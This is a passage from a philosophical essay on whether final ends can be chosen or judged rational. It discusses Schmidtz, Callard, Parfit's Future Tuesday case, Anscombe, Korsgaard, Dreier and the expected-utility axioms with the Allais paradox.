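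A Humean might say that Laura simply resolved a conflict between two desires. *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality* gives a case that fits this description, in which someone realises that a swimming race and a football match are on at the same time and gives one up. Her tastes stay the same, and next week she may do both. But Laura no longer cares about the town's good name in the way she did, and she has a new end.

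The Humean could say instead that Laura wants self-government only as a means to truth and loyalty. We can test this by supposing that the residents take charge and vote to cut off the newspaper's funding. If self-government were only a means, Laura would then have much less reason to support it. If she thinks the vote was foolish but still defends the residents' right to hold it, she wants self-government at least partly for its own sake.

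A Humean can still say that Laura wanted her ends to fit together, and that her reasoning served this desire. But when a detective gives up a theory because the evidence contradicts it, we don't usually suppose that he does so to satisfy a desire for consistent beliefs. Hume would answer that desires, unlike beliefs, can't contradict one another, so making them fit together requires a further desire. A moderate Humean can't give this answer so easily, because she already requires preferences to cohere. On her view, Laura's reasoning started from desires but did more than serve them.

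Other editors could have made their commitments fit together and reached a different result. Laura herself could have removed the conflict by deciding that truth mattered less than she had thought. In *Ultimate ends*, Richardson addresses the suspicion that his argument is circular because the people in his examples begin with roughly Aristotelian or liberal commitments. Someone who began with cruel commitments might make those fit together just as well.

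### Choosing an end and pursuing it

In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) tries to show that people can choose final ends rationally even if all practical reasoning is about means. His example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do with her life but badly wants to do something. She considers her talents and the careers open to her, and decides to become a surgeon. Years later she pursues surgery for its own sake.

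Schmidtz calls Kate's wish to settle on a career a *maieutic* end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends. Choosing surgery was a means to settling on a career, but surgery itself need not be only a means, because her reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it. If Kate had become a surgeon purely for prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to go on. But she can go on as a surgeon without any wish to settle on a career, and normally does, since she has already settled on one.

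So a desire can cause a person to have a new end that does not serve that desire. The Humean is right that Kate's reasoning began with something she wanted, and her teenage wish explains how she came to care about surgery. But she doesn't operate on people to satisfy that wish, and we can't infer that she does from how her reasoning began.

One could object that Kate's wish for a career rests on a more general wish to find things to live for, which she never fully satisfies. Perhaps she pursues surgery as a means of satisfying it. Schmidtz replies that people can have enough to live for, and should then turn down new projects. Even while the general wish lasts, surgery can give Kate something to live for only if she cares about it for its own sake.

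Schmidtz also tries not to leave the general wish as an unchosen end. Human beings start with an instinct to survive. Having something to live for strengthens the will to survive, so finding such things serves survival. Once people have found them, they need to survive to pursue them, so survival becomes a means as well as an instinct. Schmidtz compares the original instinct to a launching pad, which does its job by being left behind. Each end then gets some support from the others, but only for people who already want to live or have some other desire that can start the process.

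The Humean can accept all of this, because Schmidtz relies only on means–end reasoning. Kate's choice refutes only the further claim, which people often attach to the instrumental view, that reason has nothing to do with choosing final ends.

But a good reason to acquire an end may not be a reason to think the end worth pursuing. If a billionaire offered Kate a fortune to become passionate about counting blades of grass, she might have an excellent reason to cultivate the passion, but the grass would be no more worth counting than before. Schmidtz accepts that his account shows final ends to be rational as choices, not in themselves. He compares them mainly by how much they would give a person to live for. Kate also loves jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it would never give her the sense of competence she gets from surgery. This is a good reason for her to spend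 her life on surgery, but it concerns what surgery does for her, not for her patients.

### Learning to value something

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, would not be satisfied with Laura's reasoning. Laura may see that, given her other values, she *ought* to care about self-government, and still not care about it. If she then works at caring about it, she only becomes a more consistent version of the person she already was, which Callard calls self-cultivation. Callard is more interested in aspiration, in which someone works to acquire a value that she can't yet fully see.

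One of Callard's examples is a student in a music class, whom Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names Jane. Jane wants to love classical music for its own sake, but she doesn't yet, and has to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She also wants a good grade. Her classmate Brad would happily get a good grade without learning to appreciate anything, but Jane would refuse any method that didn't also help her appreciate music. She can't explain exactly what she expects to gain, even to herself.

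Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Jane's love of music follows from values she already has, she has not really changed. If it doesn't, it seems to be the result of luck or outside influence rather than her own work. Callard answers that the later Jane sets the standard for the earlier one. Callard allows that only Jane's present desires cause the change, but the standard for judging those desires is a value that only the later Jane will properly understand.

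Jane therefore acts on what Callard calls a proleptic, or anticipatory, reason. Part of it, such as the grade, appeals to her now, and she will appreciate the rest only later. *Proleptic Reasons* concludes that this is not an internal reason of Williams's kind, because learning a new value is not a matter of satisfying the values one already has. Williams might disagree, since he counts imagination as part of deliberation and Jane already wants to appreciate music.

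Katsafanas gives the Humean reply in detail. He once detested running, but he ran because he liked being outside, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. Running became easier, he noticed pleasures in it that he had missed before, and eventually he loved it for its own sake. He had enough reason to run at every stage, although his reasons changed. Jane likewise has ordinary reasons to go to class, since music seems to her to be worth something and people she respects love it. She doesn't fully understand her goal, but hardly anyone fully understands theirs. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* adds that Callard makes the problem look worse than it is by describing aspirants who respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them.

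Katsafanas explains well enough why Jane keeps listening. But even on his account, her later love of music does not serve the desires that got her started. Once she loves music, she has fulfilled her wish to become a music-lover, and she listens for the sake of the music. Schmidtz's distinction can explain this. Callard goes further and claims that Jane has *learned* something about what is worth valuing, where the Humean sees only a change of taste.

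Jane's progress doesn't show which of them is right. A man might work just as hard to share his new friends' contempt for foreigners. At first he has to force himself to laugh at their jokes, and he tries to see what the older members he admires see. After a year the contempt comes easily, and he thinks he finally understands. If the later self sets the standard, he has succeeded as fully as Jane. Callard can answer that the man has learned nothing, because there was no value there to learn about. That seems right, but it relies on a difference between music and contempt that doesn't come from the process of aspiring. Jane's story doesn't refute a Humean who says the two differ only in how we feel about them, but his reply doesn't show that she learned nothing either.

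### When the utility function changes

To calculate expected utilities, decision theorists normally use the utility function that a person has at the time of choice. This causes no trouble for Ana when she buys a train ticket, since her ends won't change on the way to the station. Kate's choice of career is different, because it will affect what she wants. Suppose her alternative is accountancy, which she expects to find tolerable, and that at eighteen she has these utilities:

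| Outcome | Kate's utility at eighteen |
|---|---|
| Surgeon who comes to love surgery | 9 |
| Accountant | 6 |
| Surgeon who never comes to love it | 2 |

If Kate thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of coming to love surgery, the expected utility of medicine is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, and she should choose it. If the chance is below about 57 per cent, she should choose accountancy. So a theorist can hold the utility function fixed and still evaluate a choice that will change it, as long as the outcomes include how Kate's ends turn out. Schmidtz similarly says that rational people manage their changing preferences to become who they want to be.

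This calculation relies on Kate's preferences at eighteen. We might prefer to use her later preferences, but those depend on which career she chooses. As a surgeon she might give surgery a 10, and as an accountant she might give accountancy a 10. We can't compare the two tens, just as we couldn't compare Ana's utilities with Ben's.

Jane's problem is different, because she would have to decide now how good it would be to love something she can't yet appreciate. Callard concludes that no account of a decision at a single moment can explain why aspiration is rational. This seems too strong, because people often put a rough value on something unfamiliar, such as living abroad. But Jane would think of the value she assigns as a guess that she may have to correct, whereas on the neo-Humean view that value only measures how strongly she prefers the outcome now, so it isn't a guess about anything.

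Ines and Laura change their ends while deliberating, so a utility function written down at the start would give the wrong advice by the end. A theorist can wait until they finish to write it down, but then the theory leaves out the reasoning that changed their minds. In *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, Cailloux and Meinard (2019) complain that decision theory almost entirely ignores arguments, and they propose a way to include them. An analyst shows a client pairs of arguments and asks whether one defeats the other. The client's answers may change as she hears more, so an argument is decisive only if she would not think, in any state of mind, that another argument defeats it. Her "deliberated judgment" is roughly the set of conclusions she would accept after considering all the relevant arguments.

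Laura might accept the mayor's argument for silence until someone points out that children swim in the river. On this model, an analyst should base advice to her on the ranking she would keep after hearing both arguments, even if she started with a different one. Cailloux and Meinard let the client judge which arguments defeat which, and apply no independent standard. If a man wants revenge above everything, and no argument against it would ever convince him, his deliberated judgment will still put revenge first.

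## Can a final end be irrational in itself?

On the instrumental view, the man whom no argument could turn from revenge is as rational as anyone else, as long as he has his facts right and his preferences are coherent. Some opponents of this view describe people whose ends are so peculiar that it is hard to accept that they are equally rational. Others argue from the nature of reasons, and their arguments don't depend on our judgments about such cases.

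Defenders often say that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality points out that this could mean several things. It could mean that people are incoherent only when they neglect the means to their ends. But a man who believes he ought to apologise and refuses to also seems incoherent, whether or not an apology would serve any of his ends. It could also mean that the only truth about reasons is that a reason for an end is a reason for the means. Then nobody would have a reason to do anything, because there would be no reasons for any end. Most Humeans mean that all of a person's reasons come from her desires, so that thinking about her final ends is just a way of finding out what she wants.

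### Pain on a future Tuesday

The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will come on a future Tuesday, which he doesn't care about at all. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows which will hurt more, that he will be the one in agony, and that Tuesday is only a conventional name for a day. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

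Parfit says that the man prefers the agony simply because it will be on a Tuesday. He argues that this is no reason to prefer it, and that preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational. If he is right, a preference can be irrational without resting on a factual mistake. He uses "irrational" for anything open to rational criticism, so he isn't necessarily calling the man mad.

Parfit objects to people who care less about one pain than about another that is equally bad, because they have drawn an arbitrary line between the two. He does not object to most odd desires. He thinks that likes and dislikes of the kind that make some people love cold showers and others unable to bear the squeak of chalk cannot be irrational. Someone may even have good grounds for choosing the worse of two pains, for instance as a penance or to toughen himself. Parfit also accepts whims, such as wanting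 there to be parsley on the moon just because one likes the idea, an example he borrows from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel.

Nobody is indifferent to Tuesdays, so Parfit also describes a man who is closer to the rest of us, who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because the three weeks count for him as only one and a half. Most people care less about pains that are further off, and Parfit allows that distance might be a reason for this. But he cannot see why anyone should care half as much about a pain because it will come after 53 weeks rather than 52. In a later interview, Parfit (1995) said that indifference to Tuesdays is like our own bias towards the near, but more obviously arbitrary.

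A Humean might hope that nobody who thought clearly would keep such preferences. Parfit replies that if the Humean defines clear thinking to exclude these preferences, he has already judged them irrational. If he is only predicting what clear thinkers will want, he may be wrong, and even a true prediction would not explain what is wrong with the preferences.

A better reply is that Parfit doesn't ask for a reason to love cold showers, so he shouldn't ask for a reason to disregard pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit can answer that liking a cold shower is part of what makes it pleasant, while the man's indifference on Monday doesn't make Tuesday's agony any less bad. This difference is real, but a Humean can accept it and still ask why a future pain should give a reason to someone who doesn't care about it. Here Parfit relies on the case itself and on readers finding the man's choice irrational.

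### Street's reply to Parfit

Sharon Street, a contemporary philosopher, holds that what a person has reason to do depends on what that person values. She therefore has to address the case of a man who does not value avoiding agony on Tuesdays. Her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that the man's supposed irrationality becomes much less obvious once we imagine him in detail.

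Suppose he is indifferent only in advance, as in Parfit's description. On Monday he pays the hospital £10 to replace his mild Wednesday operation with the agonising Tuesday one. At midnight he starts to care about Tuesday, and he pays another £10 to change back. He is £20 poorer and has the operation he started with. Street points out that the man is in conflict with himself, since before Tuesday he makes sure that he will suffer then, and on Tuesday he tries to undo this. It is therefore hard to tell what we are reacting to. We may dislike the conflict, or the way he imposes agony on a later self who objects to it, without thinking the indifference itself irrational.

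Suppose instead that he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain all the time, including on Tuesdays. Street calls this man Indy, and imagines that some strange evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle. Every Tuesday he becomes detached from pain, much as a Buddhist monk might while walking on hot coals. He still feels the sensation, but he stays calm and does not suffer from it in the ordinary way. He doesn't mind Tuesday's pain when he looks ahead to it or back on it either. It makes sense for Indy to book his operations for Tuesdays, just as other people book theirs for a day when the anaesthetist is in. Street concludes that Indy isn't obviously irrational.

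*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy doesn't care about Tuesdays as such. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. So he may just prefer to have pains when they won't make him suffer, which is an ordinary preference. To distinguish this preference from indifference to suffering on Tuesdays, we can offer him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both produced by a machine that prevents any detachment, if necessary by convincing him that Tuesday is Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is not indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

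The objection shows that Indy is not the man Parfit had in mind. But it is hard to describe anyone who is in agony on Tuesday and consistently indifferent to it. On Parfit's own account, a person in great pain intensely dislikes the sensation and wants it to stop. So if the man is really in agony on Tuesday, he minds it, and what he wants again conflicts with what he wanted on Monday. A Humean can then criticise him for planning what he knows he will try to undo, without saying that Tuesday's pain ought to matter to him.

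This reply does not apply to another of Parfit's cases. A man gives generously when a fire or flood hits people who live less than a mile from his home, but cares very little about people a mile and a quarter away. The limit reflects whom he cares about, not a policy to control his spending. He feels the same way every day of the week, so his attitudes don't conflict over time. Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational, since a distance of just over a mile is no reason to care less about a stranger's suffering.

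Yet Parfit also says that a person who cares about nobody else, though deplorable, may not be irrational. Together, these claims imply that the man could escape rational criticism by ceasing to care about his neighbours too. That would be odd if Parfit were objecting to an end. It makes more sense if he is objecting to how the man's concerns fit together, because the man treats similar people differently. A moderate Humean already accepts some requirements about how preferences fit together. But to accept this one, she must decide which differences between people matter, and she can't use the man's own preferences to decide, because he thinks the mile matters a great deal.

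### A saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what he wants it for, he says it isn't for anything and he just wants it. Anscombe thinks we cannot make sense of this unless he tells us what seems good to him about having the mud.

*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes two conditions from her discussion. A person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and that good must really be one of the many forms of good, though he may be wrong that the thing has it. If the man believes that mud will cure his arthritis, we understand him even if it won't, because health is a real good. But if he says the good thing about the mud is that it is brown and in a saucer, we still don't know what he is after.

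Anscombe's example of wanting a saucer of mud is about what it takes to want something, not about whether a want is irrational. She thinks that if someone could say nothing in favour of the mud, we couldn't understand him as having it as an end at all. If she is right, the Humean cannot treat desires as mere impulses towards things, or say that anything at all could be a final end.

But her test excludes very few of the ends people argue about. The avenger can say that revenge would restore his honour or give him satisfaction. Parfit's man can say that choosing Tuesday will spare him pain on Wednesday, and avoiding pain is a form of good. Even Hume's man who would let the world perish to save his finger from a scratch can say what is good about an unscratched finger. Each gives absurd or monstrous weight to something that is good in some respect, and Anscombe asks only whether there is such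 a respect.

A Humean may also doubt that we need an answer to understand the man. Perhaps the man would say he just likes the idea of the mud, as Parfit's man says about his whim involving parsley. If Anscombe accepts this, anyone can pass her test, and if she doesn't, she has to explain why the whim about parsley seems perfectly intelligible. The case thus depends on our sense of what we can understand, which varies from person to person.

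### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He has no further purpose in doing so, such as hearing music or the news or ending the silence. Quinn cannot see how this state gives him even a weak reason to turn on a radio within easy reach.

Quinn argues against the theory that to want something is to be in a state that disposes one to bring it about. If such states give people reasons, the radio man has a reason to turn on every silent radio he passes. Quinn thinks the man has no such reason, and that a desire can help to justify an action only if the person sees something good in what he wants.

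Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, replies that no Humean he knows of holds this theory. People have many dispositions that are not desires. A professor may be disposed to fall asleep in department meetings, and someone else to become tongue-tied in front of a celebrity, but neither values doing so. The radio man likewise need not want the radios on. A Humean can agree with Quinn that the man has no reason to turn them on, and explain that this is because he lacks the desire.

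Hubin suspects that Quinn would not be satisfied, because we can add to the man's state. Suppose he also feels pleased when a radio comes on and sorry when he misses one. Many people would then say that he has some reason to turn radios on. But Quinn could reply that the reason lies in the man's pleasure, which is worth having, and not in his wanting the radios on. Parfit says something similar about claustrophobia. A man who knows that a lift is safe may have an irrational desire to get out of it, but this desire makes him hate being inside, and that gives him a reason to leave.

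To separate these explanations, we would need a man who values having the radios on for its own sake, gets no pleasure from it, suffers nothing if they stay off, and can say nothing in its favour. Quinn would say that he has no reason to turn them on. A Humean would say that he does, and that he seems baffling only because we don't share his values. Neither could use the case to persuade the other.

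### Reasons from the future

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel argues that a desire someone will have later can give her a reason now. This argument about prudence, or concern for one's own future, does not depend on our reactions to strange people.

Suppose Nora will move to Lisbon next spring. She has no wish to speak Portuguese at the moment, but she knows that she will want to once she lives there. An evening class starts tonight. Nagel's argument, applied to her, runs roughly as follows:

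1. Nora thinks of herself as one person who persists through time, so next spring is as much a part of her life as tonight is.
2. Next spring she will judge that she has a reason to speak Portuguese. That judgement implies a tenseless one, that there is a reason for her to speak it then.
3. She can make the tenseless judgement at any time, so she can recognise the reason tonight.
4. A reason to achieve something is also a reason to do what will help to achieve it.
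5. So Nora has a reason to go to the class tonight, even if she has no desire tonight that it would serve.

Nagel thinks that if Nora accepted only reasons based on what she wants at the time, she would have no reason to prepare for anything she doesn't yet care about, or to regret later that she hadn't prepared. She would be cut off from the other stages of her life. Piper summarizes Nagel's view in *Nagel's Internalism*, saying that this dissociation would be so radical that it would undermine all action directed at the future.

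The instrumentalist answers that Nora has a reason to go to the class tonight because, like almost everybody, she already wants her life to go well next spring. Piper makes this point too, and adds that Nora can change her mind about important things and remain the same person, so her being the same person next spring doesn't show that her later interests are already hers. If Nora doesn't care tonight how things will go for her in Lisbon, the instrumentalist says, she has no reason to go. She can still regret not going when spring comes, because by then she will want to speak Portuguese.

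Nagel can answer part of this by saying that Nora may want her future to go well because she sees that she has reason to provide for it. The desire would then be present whenever she acts, but it would not be the source of her reason. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that the desire must be the source just because she has it, but it does not show that she would have the reason without the desire. To show that, Nagel needs his third step, which a Humean can resist. The Humean can agree tonight that there is a reason for Nora to speak Portuguese next spring, but deny that it gives her a reason to do anything before then. Parfit's man believes that he will be just as much himself on Tuesday, but this belief doesn't make him care. Nagel would say that the man is dissociated from part of his own life, and the Humean would ask why that is a failure of reason.

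Even if the argument works, the only end it requires of Nora is to care about what she will want later, whatever that turns out to be. By the same argument, a man who knows he will want revenge next year would have some reason to start preparing for it now.

### Does the means-end rule depend on reasons for ends?

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard tries to show that instrumentalists cannot accept only the requirement to take the means to one's ends. She argues that nobody can be under this requirement unless there are also principles that direct her to adopt certain ends.

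Suppose Tom has decided to count the bricks in his street and needs a ladder to see the top rows. The rule requires him to fetch the ladder or give up the count. But if nothing favours counting bricks, it is hard to see why deciding to count them should give him a reason to fetch a ladder. Korsgaard thinks the rule can give Tom a reason to fetch the ladder only if he has a reason to count the bricks.

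In Hubin's account, Korsgaard's argument for this begins, like her criticism of Hume, with the claim that people must be able to break the means-end rule. We therefore have to distinguish a person's ends from what he actually pursues. We could say that his ends are what he has reason to want, but then reason already judges ends. We could instead say that they are what he "really" wants, as opposed to what tempts him at the moment, but then we must add that he ought to pursue them even when he is tempted not to. Korsgaard says that this "ought" is not part of the means-end rule.

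In her own account, the rule gets its authority from what it is to will an end. Wallace (2001) describes the idea as a commitment. A person who chooses an end accepts a principle about what gives her reason to act, and this commits her both to taking the necessary means and to the moral law. If Tom wills the count but leaves the ladder in the shed, he fails to live up to his own commitment.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a difficulty about people who act against their better judgement. A smoker may decide to have a cigarette while seeing nothing good in it. She prescribes nothing to herself, but if she then refuses to look for a lighter, she still seems incoherent. Korsgaard also argues that if timidity or idleness always diverted someone from her ends, she would have no will of her own and so would not really be an agent. That may be true of a person who always gives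 way, but Tom can leave the ladder in the shed once and still be an agent.

Hubin's reply is the most thorough defence of the instrumental view against Korsgaard. He agrees with her about unbreakable rules, which he compares to the commands of the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who only orders people to do what they are about to do anyway. But he thinks a Humean can easily distinguish an agent's ends from her conduct. In his example, Amelia wants above all to have a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She tries to keep the peace, but only standing up to her mother would serve her end, so a Humean can advise her to pursue something else. A Humean can even advise her to give up that end if it is hopeless and takes time she needs for her other ends.

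When Korsgaard objects that a Humean must add that Amelia ought to pursue what she really wants, Hubin answers that this is not an addition. It is just what the Humean theory has claimed all along. He thinks a deeper worry lies behind her objection, and behind Quinn's radio case. The worry is that the following claims cannot all be true if anyone has reasons to act:

- Practical reason supports an action only because it serves the agent's ends.
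- An end can give a reason for the means only if there is a reason for the end.
- Nobody can assess final ends as rational or irrational in themselves.

Hubin rejects the claim that ends need reasons behind them, and he supports this with a comparison to law. A parking regulation is legally valid because a council passed it under powers granted by a higher law. Tracing the validity of each law back in this way leads to a basic rule for recognising laws. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought we must presuppose that this rule is valid too. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that it makes no sense to ask whether it is valid, because other laws are valid by meeting the test it sets, while the rule itself is neither valid nor invalid. People simply accept it, as they once accepted a metal bar in Paris as the standard metre. Nobody could check whether that bar was a metre long,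 because it was the standard. Hubin says the same of final ends. They are brute facts about a person, and for an action to be rationally advisable is just for it to be suitably related to those facts.

This removes the contradiction, because ends can now give reasons without themselves being supported by reasons. But Hubin admits that the Humean has to expect less from the word "reason". He would urge committed Nazis to act against the reasons they have in this sense. Calling an act rationally advisable for someone only assesses it by that person's own values, and people may also assess it from other standpoints. Parfit could accept nearly all of this. He could agree that the agonising operation is advisable from the man's own standpoint on Monday, and then ask whether the man has good reason to choose it. Hubin can reply that this question is not about rationality, but then his disagreement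 with Parfit is partly about what that word means, like the dispute between Dora and Emil.

### Dreier's reply

Kantians have tried to exploit a gap in Hubin's answer. Most instrumentalists think that a person who knowingly neglects the means to her ends is irrational, even if she has no desire to follow the means-end rule. *Hume and Practical Reason* (Kong 2013) explains Hampton's argument that theories of instrumental reason therefore rely on a categorical standard, one that applies to people whatever they want. If Humeans accept one such standard, they need a principled reason to reject others, such as prudence or morality.

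*Against All Reason?* denies that there is any such standard. It argues that a satisfactory version of the rule must be one that we can reasonably expect people to follow and that they can also break, and that each proposed version meets only one of these conditions.

James Dreier, by contrast, accepts that the means-end rule doesn't get its authority from a desire, and argues that this sets it apart from every other rule. He adapts a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, in which a tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that plainly follows from them. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true, but the tortoise still won't draw the conclusion. More premises of the same kind won't help, because the tortoise isn't willing to infer anything from the premises he has.

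Imagine a woman who intends to catch the noon train and believes that she must leave home at eleven to do so. She won't intend to leave at eleven, because she never applies the means-end rule. Giving her another desire, to do whatever the rule requires, wouldn't help. Leaving at eleven would then be a means to satisfying that desire too, but she doesn't take the means to her ends, so she would still stay at home. Any further desire would leave her in the same position.

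Prudence and morality differ from the means-end rule. If Nora doesn't care about her future, we could get her to care about it, and the means-end rule would then give her a reason to go to the class. But a person who rejects that rule cannot get a reason from any desire, so Dreier concludes that no one can have reasons without accepting it. This gives Humeans a principled ground for admitting one categorical rule and no others. Dreier also claims that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

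The argument doesn't depend on intuitions about mud or radios, and its negative part, that following the means-end rule cannot be just one more thing a person wants, seems right. The American philosopher Peter Railton similarly says that people who ask what good it would do them to be rational already show a commitment to instrumental rationality. The regress shows that this commitment can't be merely another of their ends. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that it could be a capacity, and that people can have a capacity and still ask why they should exercise it.

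The regress alone does not establish Dreier's positive conclusion. A person must also be conscious to respond to reasons, but nobody infers that all reasons are ultimately about consciousness. The encyclopedia entry makes a similar objection by returning to Carroll's tortoise. Conclusive evidence of a man's guilt gives a juror who has seen it a reason to believe that he is guilty, even if the juror refuses to draw the inference. Someone who believes in reasons against ends can likewise say that the harm the avenger will do may be a reason for him to stop, even if no reasoning from his own desires would lead him to do so.

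## Do the axioms of decision theory leave ends free?

Besides the means-end rule that Dreier defends, moderate Humeans usually require a person's preferences to obey the axioms of expected utility theory. The axioms don't refer to any particular end, so they seem to let a person want anything, as long as she wants it consistently. John Broome argues that they don't, because we can't apply them until we have decided which differences between outcomes it is rational to care about.

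### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated their axioms for lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. We can write A ⪯ B if a person finds B at least as preferable as A, A ≺ B if she strictly prefers B, and A ~ B if she is indifferent. The expression {pA, (1 − p)B} stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B can themselves be lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory gives these axioms:

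1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ⪯ B or B ⪯ A. The person can compare any two options.
2. Transitivity: if A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then A ⪯ C.
3. Continuity: if A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then for some probability p, {pA, (1 − p)C} ~ B. Some gamble between the worst option and the best is exactly as good to her as the middle one.
4. Independence: if A ⪯ B, then for any C and any probability p, {pA, (1 − p)C} ⪯ {pB, (1 − p)C}. Mixing the same thing into two options in the same proportion does not reverse her preference between them.

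For Ana, the traveller with an interview, let A be arriving late, B arriving on time for £30, and C arriving on time for £10. She was indifferent between B and a gamble with a 95 per cent chance of C, so p is 0.05. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists. By independence, if she prefers the train to the bus, she should also prefer a coin toss between the train and staying at home to a coin toss between the bus and staying at home.

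Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns a number to each outcome so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its unit and zero point. If u represents her preferences, so does a × u + b, for any number b and any positive a, and no other function does. Ana's utilities of 1, 0.95 and 0 could therefore become 21, 20 and 1, but not 21, 15 and 1.

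Completeness and transitivity alone give much less. With finitely many options, these two axioms guarantee only that some numbers reflect the person's ranking, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. Expected values are then meaningless, because their order can depend on which numbers we choose. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which is more than the 2.5 from an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. But we could change the 5 to 10 without changing the ranking of the four outcomes, and the second average would rise to 5.

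### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity uses a series of trades. Take the traveller who prefers the train to the bus, the bus to a taxi, and a taxi to the train, and suppose she has a bus ticket. She prefers the train, so she should be willing to pay a little, say £1, to exchange her ticket for a train ticket. She then pays £1 to exchange that for a taxi ticket, and another £1 to exchange the taxi ticket for a bus ticket. She now has a bus ticket again and £3 less, and a dealer can repeat the trades.

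The loss counts against her preferences on McClennen's pragmatic test, since she would rather have the bus ticket and the £3 than the ticket alone. She could protect herself by refusing to trade, for example by turning down the first offer if she sees all three coming. But she would then have to act against one of her preferences to avoid a certain loss, which suggests that something is wrong with having all three preferences.

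Blume and Easley point out that the money pump is an argument about how people should choose, although many economics textbooks use it to justify assuming that people's preferences are in fact transitive. In their view, it amounts to asking the reader, "you wouldn't fall into this trap, would you?" Hume could have answered that he might, since he didn't think it was contrary to reason to knowingly do worse by one's own standards.

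### A utility function for Hume's agent

Hume's most famous example of a preference that is not contrary to reason passes all four tests. Suppose that the man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched has these utilities:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Neither harm | 1 |
| Destruction of the world | 0.4 |
| Scratched finger | 0 |

If a lottery gives him a scratched finger with probability p and no harm otherwise, its expected utility is p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1, or 1 − p. This equals 0.4, the utility he assigns to the destruction of the world, when p is 0.6. So he is indifferent between the certain destruction of the world and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of a scratch. If he can avoid a thorn only by destroying the world, he will risk the thorn when the chance of a scratch is 59 per cent, but destroy the world when it is 61 per cent.

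His preferences are complete because every lottery has an expected utility, and we can always compare two numbers. They are transitive because "at least as great as" is transitive for numbers. We have just found the probability that continuity requires for these three outcomes, and a similar calculation works for any three lotteries. To check independence, we can mix each harm with an even chance of neither harm. The mixture with the world's destruction has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, and the mixture with the scratch has 0.5, so he still prefers the first. Independence holds in general because mixing two lotteries with a third multiplies their expected utilities by the same positive probability and adds the same amount to both, which can't change which is larger.

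A person who ranks lotteries by expected utility obeys the axioms, whatever utilities the outcomes have. A kinder man than Hume's might assign a utility of 1 to neither harm happening, 0.999999 to a scratched finger and 0 to the destruction of the world, but nothing in the axioms makes him more rational.

Hume's other two examples are equally easy to represent. The man who accepts his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness gives his ruin a higher utility than the stranger's uneasiness. The man who prefers his acknowledged lesser good gives that lesser good the higher utility. This is consistent because utility here measures what he prefers rather than what is good for him, and none of the axioms requires his preferences to match his opinion of his own good.

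### Ends that do not fit

The axioms restrict how a person's ends may be related, though they allow any outcome to be an end. Suppose a woman would like an extra £10 but would not accept any risk, however small, of betraying a friend to get it. Let A be the betrayal, B her present situation and C the extra £10. She prefers the lottery {pA, (1 − p)C} to B when p is 0, since the lottery is then just the £10, but she prefers B whenever p is above 0. No value of p makes her indifferent, so she violates continuity. If we gave B a utility of 0 and C a utility of 1, A would need a utility lower than any number.

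The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defends continuity with a similar case. Many people say they wouldn't accept any chance of death for $10, but they would cross the street for a $10 note they had dropped, although a car might kill them. This is good evidence that few people have ends as absolute as they suppose, but it doesn't show that a person who did have such an end, and stayed on the pavement, would be incoherent.

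Independence causes trouble for people who care about certainty. In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais described choices like the following, in which someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets at random:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

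Many people prefer L2 to L1 but L3 to L4. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $2,500 a utility of 1 and $2,400 a utility of x. Preferring L2 to L1 requires x > 0.33 + 0.66x, which simplifies to 0.34x > 0.33, but preferring L3 to L4 requires 0.33 > 0.34x. No value of x satisfies both conditions, so no utility function represents these people's preferences.

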